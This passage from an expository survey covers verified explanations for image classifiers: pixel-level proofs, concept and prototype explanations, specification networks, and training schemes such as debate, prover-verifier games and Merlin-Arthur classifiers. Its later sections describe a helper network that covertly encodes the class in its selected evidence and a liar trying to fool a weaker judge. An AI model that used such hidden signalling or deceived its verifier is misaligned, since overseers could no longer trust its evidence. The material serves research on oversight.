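| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
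| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster every time and kept fewer pixels in three of the four cases. Its sets are minimal only with respect to its own loose bounds, so a more exact verifier might free more pixels. They can still be smaller than the truly minimal sets from VeriX+, because a minimal set depends on the order in which pixels are tested and isn't necessarily the smallest possible. When VeriX+ started from FAME's result on the convolutional MNIST network, it reduced the explanation from 122 to 114 pixels, but the time rose to 34 seconds.

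All four networks are tiny, with 20 ReLU units each. Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers, on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed fewer than six of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average in about 32 minutes, leaving 548 in the explanation. For the full procedure, which adds the final tests of single pixels, they report an average of 241 freed pixels. The extra tests should free more pixels, and the paper does not explain the difference, so the lower figure is safer to plan with.

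### Guarding against one named class

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit makes a more dangerous error than one that mistakes it for a no-passing sign. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2026) presents ViTaX, which lets the user choose which wrong class to guard against.

ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly the named class's score responds to them. It then looks for the longest run from the top of this list that can vary together without the named class overtaking the original one. If $A$ is that set of pixels, $y$ the original class and $t$ the named one, the condition is

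$$l_{y,A}>u_{t,A},$$

where $l$ is a lower bound and $u$ an upper bound on a class's score while the pixels in $A$ vary. In an example with 16 features, ViTaX tests the top 16, 8, 4, 6 and 5 in turn. The proof succeeds for 4 and 5, so the answer is the top five. Halving the range in this way takes about ten queries for an MNIST picture.

The set ViTaX returns means the opposite of a sufficient set, because its pixels may change, while the pixels in a VeriX explanation must stay as they are. Wang and colleagues report 121 pixels for ViTaX and 472 for VeriX on MNIST, and 31 against 765 on traffic signs, but these numbers do not measure the same thing. A smaller ViTaX set is a weaker guarantee, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a better explanation because it is more focused. A small set means that ViTaX could prove safety for only a few pixels, perhaps because the decision is fragile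 or because the verifier's bounds are loose. On one small network, an exact verifier certified 130 pixels and a less exact one 111.

ViTaX took 12 seconds on MNIST and 47 on traffic signs, while VeriX took 700 and 1,536. ViTaX is faster partly because it proves less. The condition it proves compares only two classes, so the classifier could still choose a third, and the condition does not cover changes to pixels outside the set.

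Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on larger residual networks, taking about a minute per picture. For these networks they replaced the usual verifier with CP-Star, for which they cite a paper on probabilistic robustness, so these results should not count as proofs.

### How far these networks are from those in use

The largest network in the FaVeX experiments has about 17 million parameters and takes images of 1,024 pixels. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many. If an algorithm tested each pixel separately and every query ran to the 60-second limit, one explanation would take 35 days. This assumes the verifier handles the larger input as well as the smaller one, which is unlikely.

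*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes even these specially trained ReLU networks as small compared with those in many real applications. Many current image encoders are transformers, which multiply internal values by one another and so need other kinds of bounds. A team that wants this guarantee for a cat-or-dog classifier has to plan for it from the start, using small pictures, a small ReLU network and training for robustness. It cannot expect to add the guarantee later to an encoder with hundreds of millions of parameters.

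### Small changes, unnamed pixels and rival sets

The proof covers only changes within $\varepsilon$. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 experiments was 16/255, or about 0.06. Turning a slit pupil into a round one means darkening the iris on both sides, perhaps from a brightness of 0.6 to nearly 0, and a cloud might dim the whole scene by a fifth. No proof at this radius covers either change. A much larger radius would cover more realistic changes, but it would make the proofs harder and the sufficient sets larger, until the sets contained nearly every pixel.

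The small radius also makes the freed pixels easy to misread. Suppose a classifier labels an image "cat" mainly because of a red collar. Changing the collar's pixels by 0.06 leaves it visibly red, and the class may stay the same. The algorithm can then free every pixel of the collar, even though painting the collar out would change the class. Small changes to the freed pixels don't change the class, but those pixels may still be part of the reason for the decision.

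The proof also doesn't link the set of pixels to a named trait, such as "slit pupils". Its guarantee about the pixels is still much stronger than a heat map's.

Finally, several minimal sets can be equally valid. For the three-pixel picture, one explanation consists of pixel 1 alone and the other omits pixel 1. A user who receives only one explanation may draw the wrong conclusion about the pixels it leaves out. Counterfactuals also depend on the order. On the same three CIFAR-10 photographs, FaVeX found 467 pixels with counterfactuals in one order and 513 in another.

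A builder can reduce this ambiguity by finding the pixels that belong to every sufficient set. These are exactly the pixels that can change the class by themselves, so one query per pixel finds them all. In the three-pixel picture, no pixel qualifies at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but at $\varepsilon=0.2$ pixel 1 is in both minimal sets. Marking such pixels separately would show the user which parts of the explanation do not depend on the order.

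### Checking the verifier

All these guarantees require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it reports a proof only if the property holds. But a verifier is a large program that may contain mistakes, and it also rounds numbers. In the 32-bit format common in neural networks, 100,000,000 plus 1 comes out as 100,000,000, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. If the true lower bound on the cat's lead is just below zero, rounding can make it appear positive. The classifier also rounds, so a proof about its exact formulas may not hold for the running program if the lead is very close to zero.

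Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier on it. To make a proof equally checkable, the verifier has to write out a certificate, which lists the cases and shows why the class cannot change in each one. Take the earlier example with the lead $0.04-\mathrm{ReLU}(d)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2d)$, and suppose that the lead could be zero or less. If $d\ge 0$, this would mean

$$0.04+d\le 0,$$

and since $d$ is not negative, 0.04 would have to be zero or less, which is impossible. If $d<0$, the lead is 0.04, and the contradiction is immediate.

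A separate program can check that the two cases cover every value of $d$ and that the arithmetic is right. It can use exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and it can be short enough for a person to review because it does not have to search for the proof. Marabou, the verifier that VeriX+ uses, has a mode that produces certificates of this kind, but they can become very long because they need an entry for every case the verifier examined.

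FAME's sum over pixels is much shorter, and anyone can recompute it. But its terms come from linear bounds on the network, so a complete check must also confirm that each bound holds for its ReLU.

A checker can verify an explanation without repeating the deletion algorithm. To confirm that the set of pixels is sufficient, it needs only one certificate, for the region in which all the freed pixels vary together. To confirm that the set is also minimal, it needs one counterexample for each pixel in the set, in which only that pixel and the freed ones change. It can test each counterexample by running the classifier once. Mistakes in the order of testing, the batches or the reuse of earlier splits cannot produce a false guarantee, because the checker does not rely on any of these steps.

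## Proving that the stated traits settle the class

A proof about pixels must cover every layer of the network, and it doesn't identify any traits. In a concept bottleneck model, the step from traits to class is much smaller. It is often a single weighted sum, so a person can prove by hand which traits settle the class. This proof takes the trait scores as given, so it holds even if they don't depend on the right parts of the image.

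### Sufficient sets of the four-trait classifier

In the daylight photograph, the four-trait classifier detected slit pupils ($s$), long whiskers ($w$) and a collar ($c$), but no long muzzle ($m$). Each trait is scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, so the total is $4s+2w-4m-c=5$, and any positive total means "cat". To test whether some of these traits are sufficient for "cat", we hold them fixed and give every other trait the value that makes the total lowest.

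| Traits held fixed | Worst values of the others | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slit pupils, long whiskers | long muzzle, collar | 4 + 2 − 4 − 1 = 1 | cat |
| Slit pupils, no long muzzle | no long whiskers, collar | 4 − 1 = 3 | cat |
| Long whiskers, no long muzzle | no slit pupils, collar | 2 − 1 = 1 | cat |
| Slit pupils | no long whiskers, long muzzle, collar | 4 − 4 − 1 = −1 | dog |
| Long whiskers | no slit pupils, long muzzle, collar | 2 − 4 − 1 = −3 | dog |
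| No long muzzle | no slit pupils, no long whiskers, collar | −1 | dog |
| Collar | no slit pupils, no long whiskers, long muzzle | −4 − 1 = −5 | dog |

Any two of the first three traits are enough to settle the class, but no single trait is. The collar belongs to no minimal set because it is already present in the photograph. Its presence is the value least favorable to "cat", so holding it fixed rules nothing out.

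The explanation "slit pupils, long whiskers, no long muzzle" is therefore sufficient but not minimal. The extra trait is useful because if a user finds that one of the three is wrong, the other two still settle the class.

This classifier outputs "cat" exactly when at least two of the three signs are present, so whiskers and slit pupils have equal influence. Its weights are misleading because slit pupils count for 4 and whiskers for 2, which makes the pupils seem twice as important.

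Graded scores change the result. If the slit-pupil score is 0.9 and the whisker score is 0.7, the worst total with both fixed is $3.6+1.4-4-1=0$, which means "dog". Fixing the collar score at 0.9 as well raises the worst total to 0.1, so the collar now belongs to a minimal set. A user who reads "slit pupils, long whiskers and a collar, therefore cat" would think that the collar is evidence for a cat, although its weight is negative. The collar is in the explanation only because a higher collar score would have changed the class to "dog".

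To find the contrastive sets, we start from the total of 5 and change traits until it is no longer positive. No single change is enough, because none lowers the total below 1. Changing any two of the pupils, whiskers and muzzle changes the answer, with totals of −1, −3 and −1. The minimal contrastive sets are thus the same three pairs as the minimal sufficient sets. This match is peculiar to majority votes, and for most classifiers the two kinds of set differ.

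### Finding all the sets and choosing one

With four traits, a person can try every combination. With 300 traits, a program needs a method. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, adapt an algorithm called XpEnum, which relies on the fact that every sufficient set shares a trait with every contrastive set. It proposes a smallest set that meets this condition for the contrastive sets found so far, and tests it. If the test fails, the traits outside the proposal form a contrastive set, which the algorithm shrinks and adds to its list. On the cat photograph it could run as follows:

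| Proposed set | Sufficient? | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|
| the empty set | no | {pupils, whiskers} is contrastive |
| {pupils} | no | {whiskers, muzzle} is contrastive |
| {whiskers} | no | {pupils, muzzle} is contrastive |
| {pupils, whiskers} | yes | first sufficient set |
| {pupils, muzzle} | yes | second sufficient set |
| {whiskers, muzzle} | yes | third sufficient set |

Every further proposal would contain one of the sufficient sets already found, so the algorithm stops.

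The builder now has three correct explanations and must choose which to print. One option is the set with the highest worst-case total, which is slit pupils and no long muzzle, with a total of 3. This explanation stays correct under the largest errors in the scores. It is also easy to find with a budget like the one FAME uses for pixels. Freeing a trait can lower the total of 5 by up to 4 for the pupils, 2 for the whiskers, 4 for the muzzle and 0 for the collar, and the reductions for the freed traits must add up to less than 5. Starting with the smallest reductions, the builder can free the collar and the whiskers but must keep the pupils and the muzzle. With two classes and a weighted sum, this method always gives a smallest sufficient set.

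But the set with the highest total doesn't help if the reader can't check its traits. If the cat has turned its eyes away, the whiskers and muzzle make a better explanation, even with a margin of only 1. A builder who knows from occlusion tests that the whisker score is unreliable would avoid any set that includes whiskers.

An auditor should look at all three, because the classifier follows each rule on every image. "Long whiskers and no long muzzle" also describes a pug with long whiskers, which the classifier would label a cat. An auditor who saw only "slit pupils and no long muzzle" might never think of pugs.

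### Erasing traits from a finished network

Most networks have no trait scores to hold fixed. Canizales and colleagues look for traits in the internal vector of an ordinary network and delete them there. They use CLIP, a model that places pictures and texts in one vector space. To get a direction for each trait, they put its name into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a {}", and average the captions' CLIP vectors. A linear map, learned from example pictures, translates the network's vectors into CLIP's space, and another translates them back.

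The simplest way to erase a trait is to subtract the part of the vector that points in the trait's direction, but trait directions usually overlap. Suppose the vector is $(2,1)$, "slit pupils" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "whiskers" has $(0.6,0.8)$. The products with the two directions are both 2. Subtracting the slit-pupil part leaves $(0,1)$, whose product with "whiskers" is only 0.8, so the subtraction has removed more than half of the whiskers too. The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues propose, Ortho, looks for the nearest vector that has a product of 0 with the erased trait and unchanged products with all the others:

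$$r=z-CG^{+}(C^{\top}z-t).$$

Here $z$ is the original vector, the columns of $C$ are the trait directions, $t$ lists the desired products, and $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G=C^{\top}C$, which corrects for overlaps between directions. In the example, the result is $(0,2.5)$, and the whisker product is still 2.

The paper compares Ortho with two older methods for erasing a trait. SPLiCE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few trait directions and drops the one to be erased. In VGG19, the rewriting often changed the class even before a trait was dropped, so the paper does not use SPLiCE there. LEACE changes the vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the trait, but this takes much more computation.

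A set of traits counts as sufficient if the class stays the same whichever of the other traits the program erases. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the four-trait classifier, because erasing can remove a trait but cannot add one. If the free traits of the cat photograph could only disappear, slit pupils alone would be sufficient, with a worst total of $4-1=3$. This total is higher than it would be if traits could also be added, because erasing traits from the photograph never produces a slit-eyed animal with a long muzzle, such as a fox.

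Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. They also tested models including ResNet18 and VGG19 on EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. The trait lists contained 150 to 300 common words. For pictures that VGG19 correctly classified as cats, the most productive search found an average of 714 sufficient sets and 337 contrastive sets per picture. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the search found more than 10,000 sufficient sets.

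A person can't read 714 explanations, but many recur from one picture to the next. In each of the four groups of pictures that the paper discusses in detail, five or fewer sets of traits covered every picture under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two traits usually applied to more pictures than larger sets. This makes the method more useful for learning how a network recognises cats in general than for justifying a single answer.

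Some of the sets show that the classifier relies on the background. "Forest" alone was enough to settle the class for some pictures of deer, and "harbour" for some ships. Other sets are harder to interpret, such as "boat, sausage, wreck, sea", one of the five most widely applicable sets for CLIP's ships. "Sausage" may reflect a real quirk of CLIP or only a poorly chosen direction, and the proof cannot establish which. When Gemini 3 Pro judged which words were relevant to each class, a considerable share of the explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant traits.

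### What the guarantee depends on

If the explanation contains 10 of 300 traits, the program would have to check $2^{290}$ combinations of the other 290, a number with 88 digits. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the class is right with some traits erased, restoring any of them doesn't change it. The program then only has to erase all 290 at once and run the network a single time. If the class is still right, it is also right for every other combination.

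The assumption fails when a trait counts against the class. If the collar's weight in the four-trait classifier were −3 instead of −1, the photograph would still have a total of $4+2-3=3$. Erasing everything except the whiskers would leave a total of 2, so by the single check the whiskers are sufficient. But restoring the collar would lower the total to −1 and change the answer to "dog".

To see how often this happens, Canizales and colleagues took widely applicable explanations, restored up to ten random traits one at a time, and checked the class each time. The class stayed the same in 75 per cent of the checks for VGG19's cats, and in 53 to 99 per cent across the eight groups with enough pictures. They regard this as support for a probabilistic version of the assumption. But every failed check shows that the set was not sufficient for that picture, which means that many of the explanations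 called sufficient do not meet the paper's own definition.

The contrastive sets are better supported because the program erases each set and observes that the class changes, which needs no assumption. Canizales and colleagues also prove that a minimal contrastive set has the same definition with or without monotonicity. However, XpEnum can return a set that is too large, because it shrinks sets by removing one trait at a time. If erasing $\{a,b,c\}$ changes the class but erasing any two of them does not, XpEnum stops at $\{a,b,c\}$, even though erasing $a$ alone might also change the class.

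Everything also depends on whether erasing "horns" really removes the horns. Canizales and colleagues checked this with separate trait detectors trained on labelled pictures, for which a score near 1 means that the trait is present. For one group of pictures, the results were:

| Network | Horn score at first | After translation to CLIP and back | After erasing "horns" | After erasing "wings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
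| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

In VGG19, translating the vector to CLIP's space and back lowered the horn score by more than erasing the horns did. In ResNet18, almost two thirds of the translated score remained after the erasure. Erasing "wings" hardly affected the horn score here, but traits are not always so well separated. In another check, erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel score from 0.92 to 0.79, and erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84, although the pictures showed no ears. The translation may account for part of both drops. A statement such as "the class changes without horns" therefore means only that the class changes when the program makes a particular edit to the vector.

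### How many prototypes a proof needs

Prototype networks are better suited to such a proof because their heads actually compute the class from a list of similarities. But the earlier example of two penguins showed that ProtoPNet's best match can be the same for opposite answers. To address this, Soria and colleagues use an abductive latent explanation, which is a set of similarities that guarantees the class, given what those similarities imply about all the others.

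In the penguin example, the explanation "royal beak, similarity 8" implies that no other prototype has a similarity above 8, since ProtoPNet lists the best match first. The check gives every unlisted prototype the value within its limits that most favours the emperor penguin:

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Actual similarity | Worst case, one listed | Worst case, two listed |
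|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Emperor score** | | | 47 | 216 | 81 |
| **Royal score** | | | 115 | 120 | 95 |

With only the royal beak listed, the emperor could win by 216 to 120. Adding the next-best match, a yellow neck patch with a similarity of 3, means no remaining prototype can have a similarity above 3. The royal penguin then wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81, which completes the proof.

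The yellow neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, but it belongs in the proof that the bird is a royal penguin because its low similarity shows that none of the remaining traits matched well. The printed explanation should therefore also state the upper limit on those traits: "a royal beak at 8, a yellow neck patch at 3, and nothing else above 3".

With more classes, the program repeats the check for every rival. If $c$ is the predicted class and $k$ a rival, the proof requires

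$$\sum_j (w_{jk}-w_{jc})\,a_j^{*}+b_k-b_c\le 0,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the head's weights and constants. The value $a_j^{*}$ is the upper limit on prototype $j$'s similarity if the prototype favours the rival, and the lower limit otherwise. No network verifier is necessary, since the check is a single sum for each rival.

Proofs for real networks need far more than two prototypes. Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with ten prototypes per class and added matches in descending order until the proof succeeded. The average proof needed 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 41 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 78 for the cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets and 239 for the CUB birds. They conclude that nearly all the original ten-prototype explanations were insufficient for the networks they used.

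Wrong answers needed longer explanations than correct ones. In a collection of car pictures, explanations used an average of 12 prototypes for correct answers and 141 for wrong ones. A very long explanation could therefore be a sign that the answer is wrong, but the averages are not enough to tell how often correct answers also have very long explanations.

The program can also use the known distances between prototypes to limit the unlisted similarities geometrically. If a patch is at a distance of 1 from a cat's-ear prototype, and that prototype is 5 from a dog's-ear prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the dog's ear. Knowing the patch's distances to two prototypes narrows down its position further. If it is 3 from one and 4 from the other, and the two are 5 apart, it lies within 2.4 of a known point between them.

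These limits worked well on CIFAR-10, where each picture has a single patch and the first method needed 9 distances on average instead of 41 prototypes. Pictures in Oxford-IIIT Pets have 49 patches, each with its own distances, and even correct answers needed about 750 distances.

### Other prototype networks

Many newer prototype networks do not use ordinary distances. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien et al., 2026) gives the corresponding limits for four of these designs.

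TesNet compares directions using cosine similarity, and angles follow a rule similar to the one for distances. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 70 degrees from a second, the patch is between 50 and 90 degrees from the second, so their cosine similarity is between 0 and 0.64. Networks that represent each prototype as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points, produce probabilities that the program can convert back into distances. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the picture from its highest similarity, so the program needs limits on both.

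The argument is simpler for PIP-Net, which applies softmax at each patch so that the similarities there add up to 1. If "cat's ear" has 0.9, the other prototypes at that patch share the remaining 0.1. Most of the head's weights are zero and none are negative. The program can list the prototypes with a positive weight for "cat", which determines the cat score exactly, and then only has to bound the scores of the other classes.

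The table shows the shortest average proof that each network achieved when the program counted whole prototypes.

| Network | Accuracy, Pets | Prototypes needed, Pets | Accuracy, CUB | Prototypes needed, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 89.3% | 99 | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 87.5% | 63 | 81.4% | 95 |
| TesNet | 93.2% | about 16 | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 88.7% | 30 | 82.7% | 18 |

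TesNet's proofs used 4.4 per cent of its prototypes, which comes to about 16 if TesNet, like ProtoPNet, had ten for each of the 37 breeds. The number of prototypes needed varied widely between pictures. PIP-Net's proofs for birds used 18 on average, with a standard deviation of 38, so some pictures needed many more.

The choice of network matters at least as much as the method of proof. PIP-Net's proofs for Pets took less than a tenth of a second, while the distance-based methods ran out of time on the birds for both TesNet and the Gaussian network. Before training, a builder who wants short proofs should choose a head with few, non-negative weights. Even so, 16 or 30 unnamed patches are a lot for a reader to compare with a photograph.

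### The specification problem

All these proofs start from similarities, trait scores or edited vectors, so none of them proves that a picture with slit pupils and long whiskers is classified as "cat". That would require a formula for which grids of pixels show slit pupils. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a car that must slow down at a stop sign. A formal version of this rule would have to describe in pixels every position, shape and orientation of a stop sign. Anyone who had such a description could use it to program a detector without machine learning. Bollig makes the same point about cats and dogs.

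Writing an exact formula for a trait such as "slit pupils" is difficult, so a builder might use a second network to define it. That network can also be wrong, and proving it right would need another definition. A proof that relies on it therefore establishes only that the two networks agree, though both could be wrong. An exact definition would avoid this problem, but it would also make the classifier superfluous.

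Xie and colleagues accept the second option and try to make it useful. They call the extra network a specification network. If $g$ is a trusted stop-sign detector and $f$ the network that controls the car, the rule becomes

$$g(x)=\text{“yes”}\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=\text{“decelerate”},$$

which an existing verifier can check by treating both networks as one large formula. They built such a tool on top of Marabou and used it on networks for traffic signs and handwritten digits. For the cat, three detectors could look for slit pupils, long whiskers and a long muzzle, and the rule would require the answer "cat" whenever they report the first two without the third.

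If the pupil detector misses the slit pupils in a blurred photograph, the rule doesn't apply to it, and nothing in the proof reveals the gap. If the detector reports slit pupils in a picture of random noise, the verifier may return that picture as a counterexample, and a person can recognise the mistake. The most dangerous mistakes are those the detector and the classifier share. If both have learned to rely on collars, for example, the proof can succeed for the wrong reason. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference detectors.

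The objection still applies, but the unproved part is now in a better place, because people can test a slit-pupil detector by itself, for example by masking the eyes, and reuse it for many classifiers. The detector could also help check a concept bottleneck model's own traits. A builder could use the verifier to look for a picture in which the model's slit-pupil score is high but the independent detector finds no slit pupils, such as, perhaps, a round-eyed cat with a bell collar. However, the verifier would have to handle two networks at once, and it often can't handle even one.

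CLIP can provide the definitions without a new detector for every trait. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, write rules that compare two traits, such as "if the network answers 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears". They translate the internal vectors of a ResNet18 into CLIP's space with a linear map and compare the cosines. If $z$ is the translated vector and $p$ and $q$ are the directions for wheels and ears, the comparison is

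$$\frac{z\cdot p}{\|z\|\,\|p\|}>\frac{z\cdot q}{\|z\|\,\|q\|}.$$

The length of $z$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality. The head of this network is also linear, so an ordinary solver can check a rule within seconds. The calculation doesn't need to include the encoder, because the rule concerns only the vectors that the encoder produces.

Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's representation of the traits. They tested this representation on labelled pictures, and the expected comparisons for trucks and cars mostly held, except those involving the trait "text". The translation also introduces errors. In one case, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the picture correctly but classified the translated vector as a ship. A rule about "wings" would then apply to the information left after encoding and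 translation, which may differ from what a person sees in the photograph.

The solver also needs a defined set of vectors to check. Mangal and colleagues took all the pictures that the network classified as trucks, recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers in the internal vector, and checked every vector within those limits. The resulting box contains many combinations that no picture produces. For example, if one number is high only for trucks seen from the front and another only for trucks seen from the side, the box still includes vectors in which both are high. The solver found many violations in the box, often because of these unrealistic combinations. Smaller boxes had fewer violations, but some of those with none contained only one picture.

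A specification of "cat" would also need a specification of "photograph", and nobody knows how to describe the set of all realistic photographs mathematically. Xie and colleagues propose using another learned network to do this, but it would have the same kind of gaps. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking the rules while the classifier is running. For each new photograph, a program would compute whether the required traits outweigh the others and raise an alarm if they do not. This gives up the guarantee for unseen pictures but does not require a description of them.

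## Training against a network that picks misleading evidence

The proofs in the previous two sections examine a classifier that is already trained. Another approach makes the evidence part of the training. One network, the helper, selects a few parts or features of the picture, and a second network, the judge, has to name the class from that selection alone. A third network, the adversary, also selects from the picture but is trained to make the judge name the wrong class. The adversary can only select what is in the picture, so all its evidence is true. The judge's input doesn't indicate which network made the selection.

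For the daylight photograph of the cat, the helper might select the slit pupils, while the adversary shows only the red collar. The four-trait classifier would fail as a judge here. It gives the collar a weight of −1 and would count the hidden traits as 0, so it would total −1 and answer "dog". Both cats and dogs wear collars, so a good judge should abstain by giving its additional answer, "don't know".

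### Why a helper alone is not enough

Without the adversary, the helper can turn its selection into a code, because it sees the whole picture while the judge sees only the selected part. Suppose every photograph of a cat or dog also shows a collar and some grass. The helper selects the collar if the animal is a cat and the grass if it is a dog. The judge learns the code and is always right. The explanation for a cat is then the collar, although a collar is no evidence of species. The helper recognised the cat by some other feature, which the explanation leaves out. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trick with boats and islands, where the helper selects the sea for one class and the sky for the other.

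Such codes can arise by accident. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a selector to pick about a tenth of each beer review, regardless of whether the review was positive. A second network learned to classify the training reviews from these fragments with about 95 per cent accuracy. A network trained on complete reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The second network's accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised many of the fragments. But in one hand-picked example, a selector trained in the usual way picked a full stop as evidence that a review was positive. The researchers' remedy also uses an adversary.

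If the helper uses a collar to signal "cat", the adversary can mislead the judge by selecting the collar in a picture of a dog. The judge answers "cat", and training penalises the mistake. The judge can avoid the penalty by abstaining whenever it receives a collar, but then it also abstains when the helper selects one. To raise the judge's accuracy again, the helper has to select evidence that the adversary can seldom find in pictures of dogs, such as slit pupils.

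### Debates over digits and games with a prover

The idea comes from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true statement, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a game over handwritten digits. The judge had learned to recognise a digit from six random pixels of the pen strokes, with 59.4 per cent accuracy. Two search programs then had access to the whole digit. The honest program claimed the correct digit and the other claimed a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge chose the claim it scored higher, and the honest program won for 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, the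 judge's accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent on random pixels to 85.2 per cent in the game.

Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, so the experiment tested all nine possible lies for each picture and counted a loss for the honest program if any succeeded. Making the liar commit to one claim was important, because when it could change its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels.

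Irving and colleagues also had people debate whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If one debater truthfully points to the cat's green eye and the other claims it is a blade of grass, the liar has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

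In a prover-verifier game, a single prover acts as both helper and adversary. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, rewarded the prover when the verifier gave one particular answer, correct or not. In one task, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares. It could examine only part of the grid, and the prover suggested where to look.

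A verifier that is accurate during training may have learned to recognise some habit of the prover it trained with, rather than to check the evidence. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99 per cent of them when a program optimised the prover's messages directly. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The paper calls these figures both precision and specificity, but only specificity, the share of false claims rejected, is consistent with its other results.

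The outcome also depends on which network commits to its strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to its rule before the prover chooses its messages and before either receives the picture, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound procedures. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing useful. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) extends the theorem to a game in which one network faithfully rewrites a solver's answer and another generates an argument for a wrong one.

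### The Merlin-Arthur classifier

Anil and colleagues' theorem assumes that a perfect procedure exists. This is unrealistic for photographs, some of which show neither the pupils nor the muzzle. Wäldchen and colleagues designed a classifier that has a guarantee even though it can make mistakes. They call the helper Merlin, the adversary Morgana and the judge Arthur.

The helper and the adversary each select a limited number of pixels, and a program replaces all the others with a fixed or random value. The judge then gives a probability to each class and to "don't know". If $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_{\text{abstain}}$ that of "don't know", the losses are

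$$L_{\text{help}}=-\log p_{\text{correct}},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=-\log\,(p_{\text{correct}}+p_{\text{abstain}}).$$

The program calculates $L_{\text{help}}$ from the helper's selection and $L_{\text{adv}}$ from the adversary's. The helper tries to make $L_{\text{help}}$ small, and the adversary tries to make $L_{\text{adv}}$ large. The judge minimises a mixture of the two,

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{help}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

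where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much resistance to the adversary counts. Suppose the judge sees only the cat's collar and gives 0.1 to "cat", 0.7 to "dog" and 0.2 to "don't know". Then $L_{\text{adv}}$ is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. If it gives 0.9 to "don't know" and 0.05 to each animal, the loss falls to 0.05. Abstaining is no help with the helper's evidence, because $L_{\text{help}}$ counts only the correct class.

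After training, completeness is the share of test pictures that the judge classifies correctly from the helper's selection. Soundness is the share for which the adversary fails to make the judge choose the wrong class, so both a correct answer and "don't know" count as successes. For the guarantee, Wäldchen and colleagues use the lower of the two classes' scores on each measure.

### How much information the evidence carries

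A piece of evidence has a precision of 0.95 if 95 per cent of the pictures that contain it belong to the same class as the picture from which the helper selected it. If $p$ is the average precision of the helper's selections, the average information that they carry about the class is at least

$$H(\text{class})-H_b(p),\qquad H_b(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H(\text{class})$ is the uncertainty about the class before anyone sees the evidence, and $H_b(p)$ is the most that can remain afterwards on average. For two equally likely classes the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. With $p=0.95$, the remaining uncertainty is at most

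$$0.95\cdot 0.074+0.05\cdot 4.322\approx 0.29,$$

so the evidence carries at least about 0.71 of the 1 bit. With a precision of 0.5, as for a collar that is equally common on cats and dogs, the bound is 0.

Measuring precision directly means finding other pictures with the same evidence. This is rarely possible for photographs, because a patch large enough to show a cat's eye hardly ever recurs exactly. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore derive a lower limit for the precision from the two error rates that anyone can measure. If completeness is $1-\varepsilon_c$ and soundness is $1-\varepsilon_s$, then

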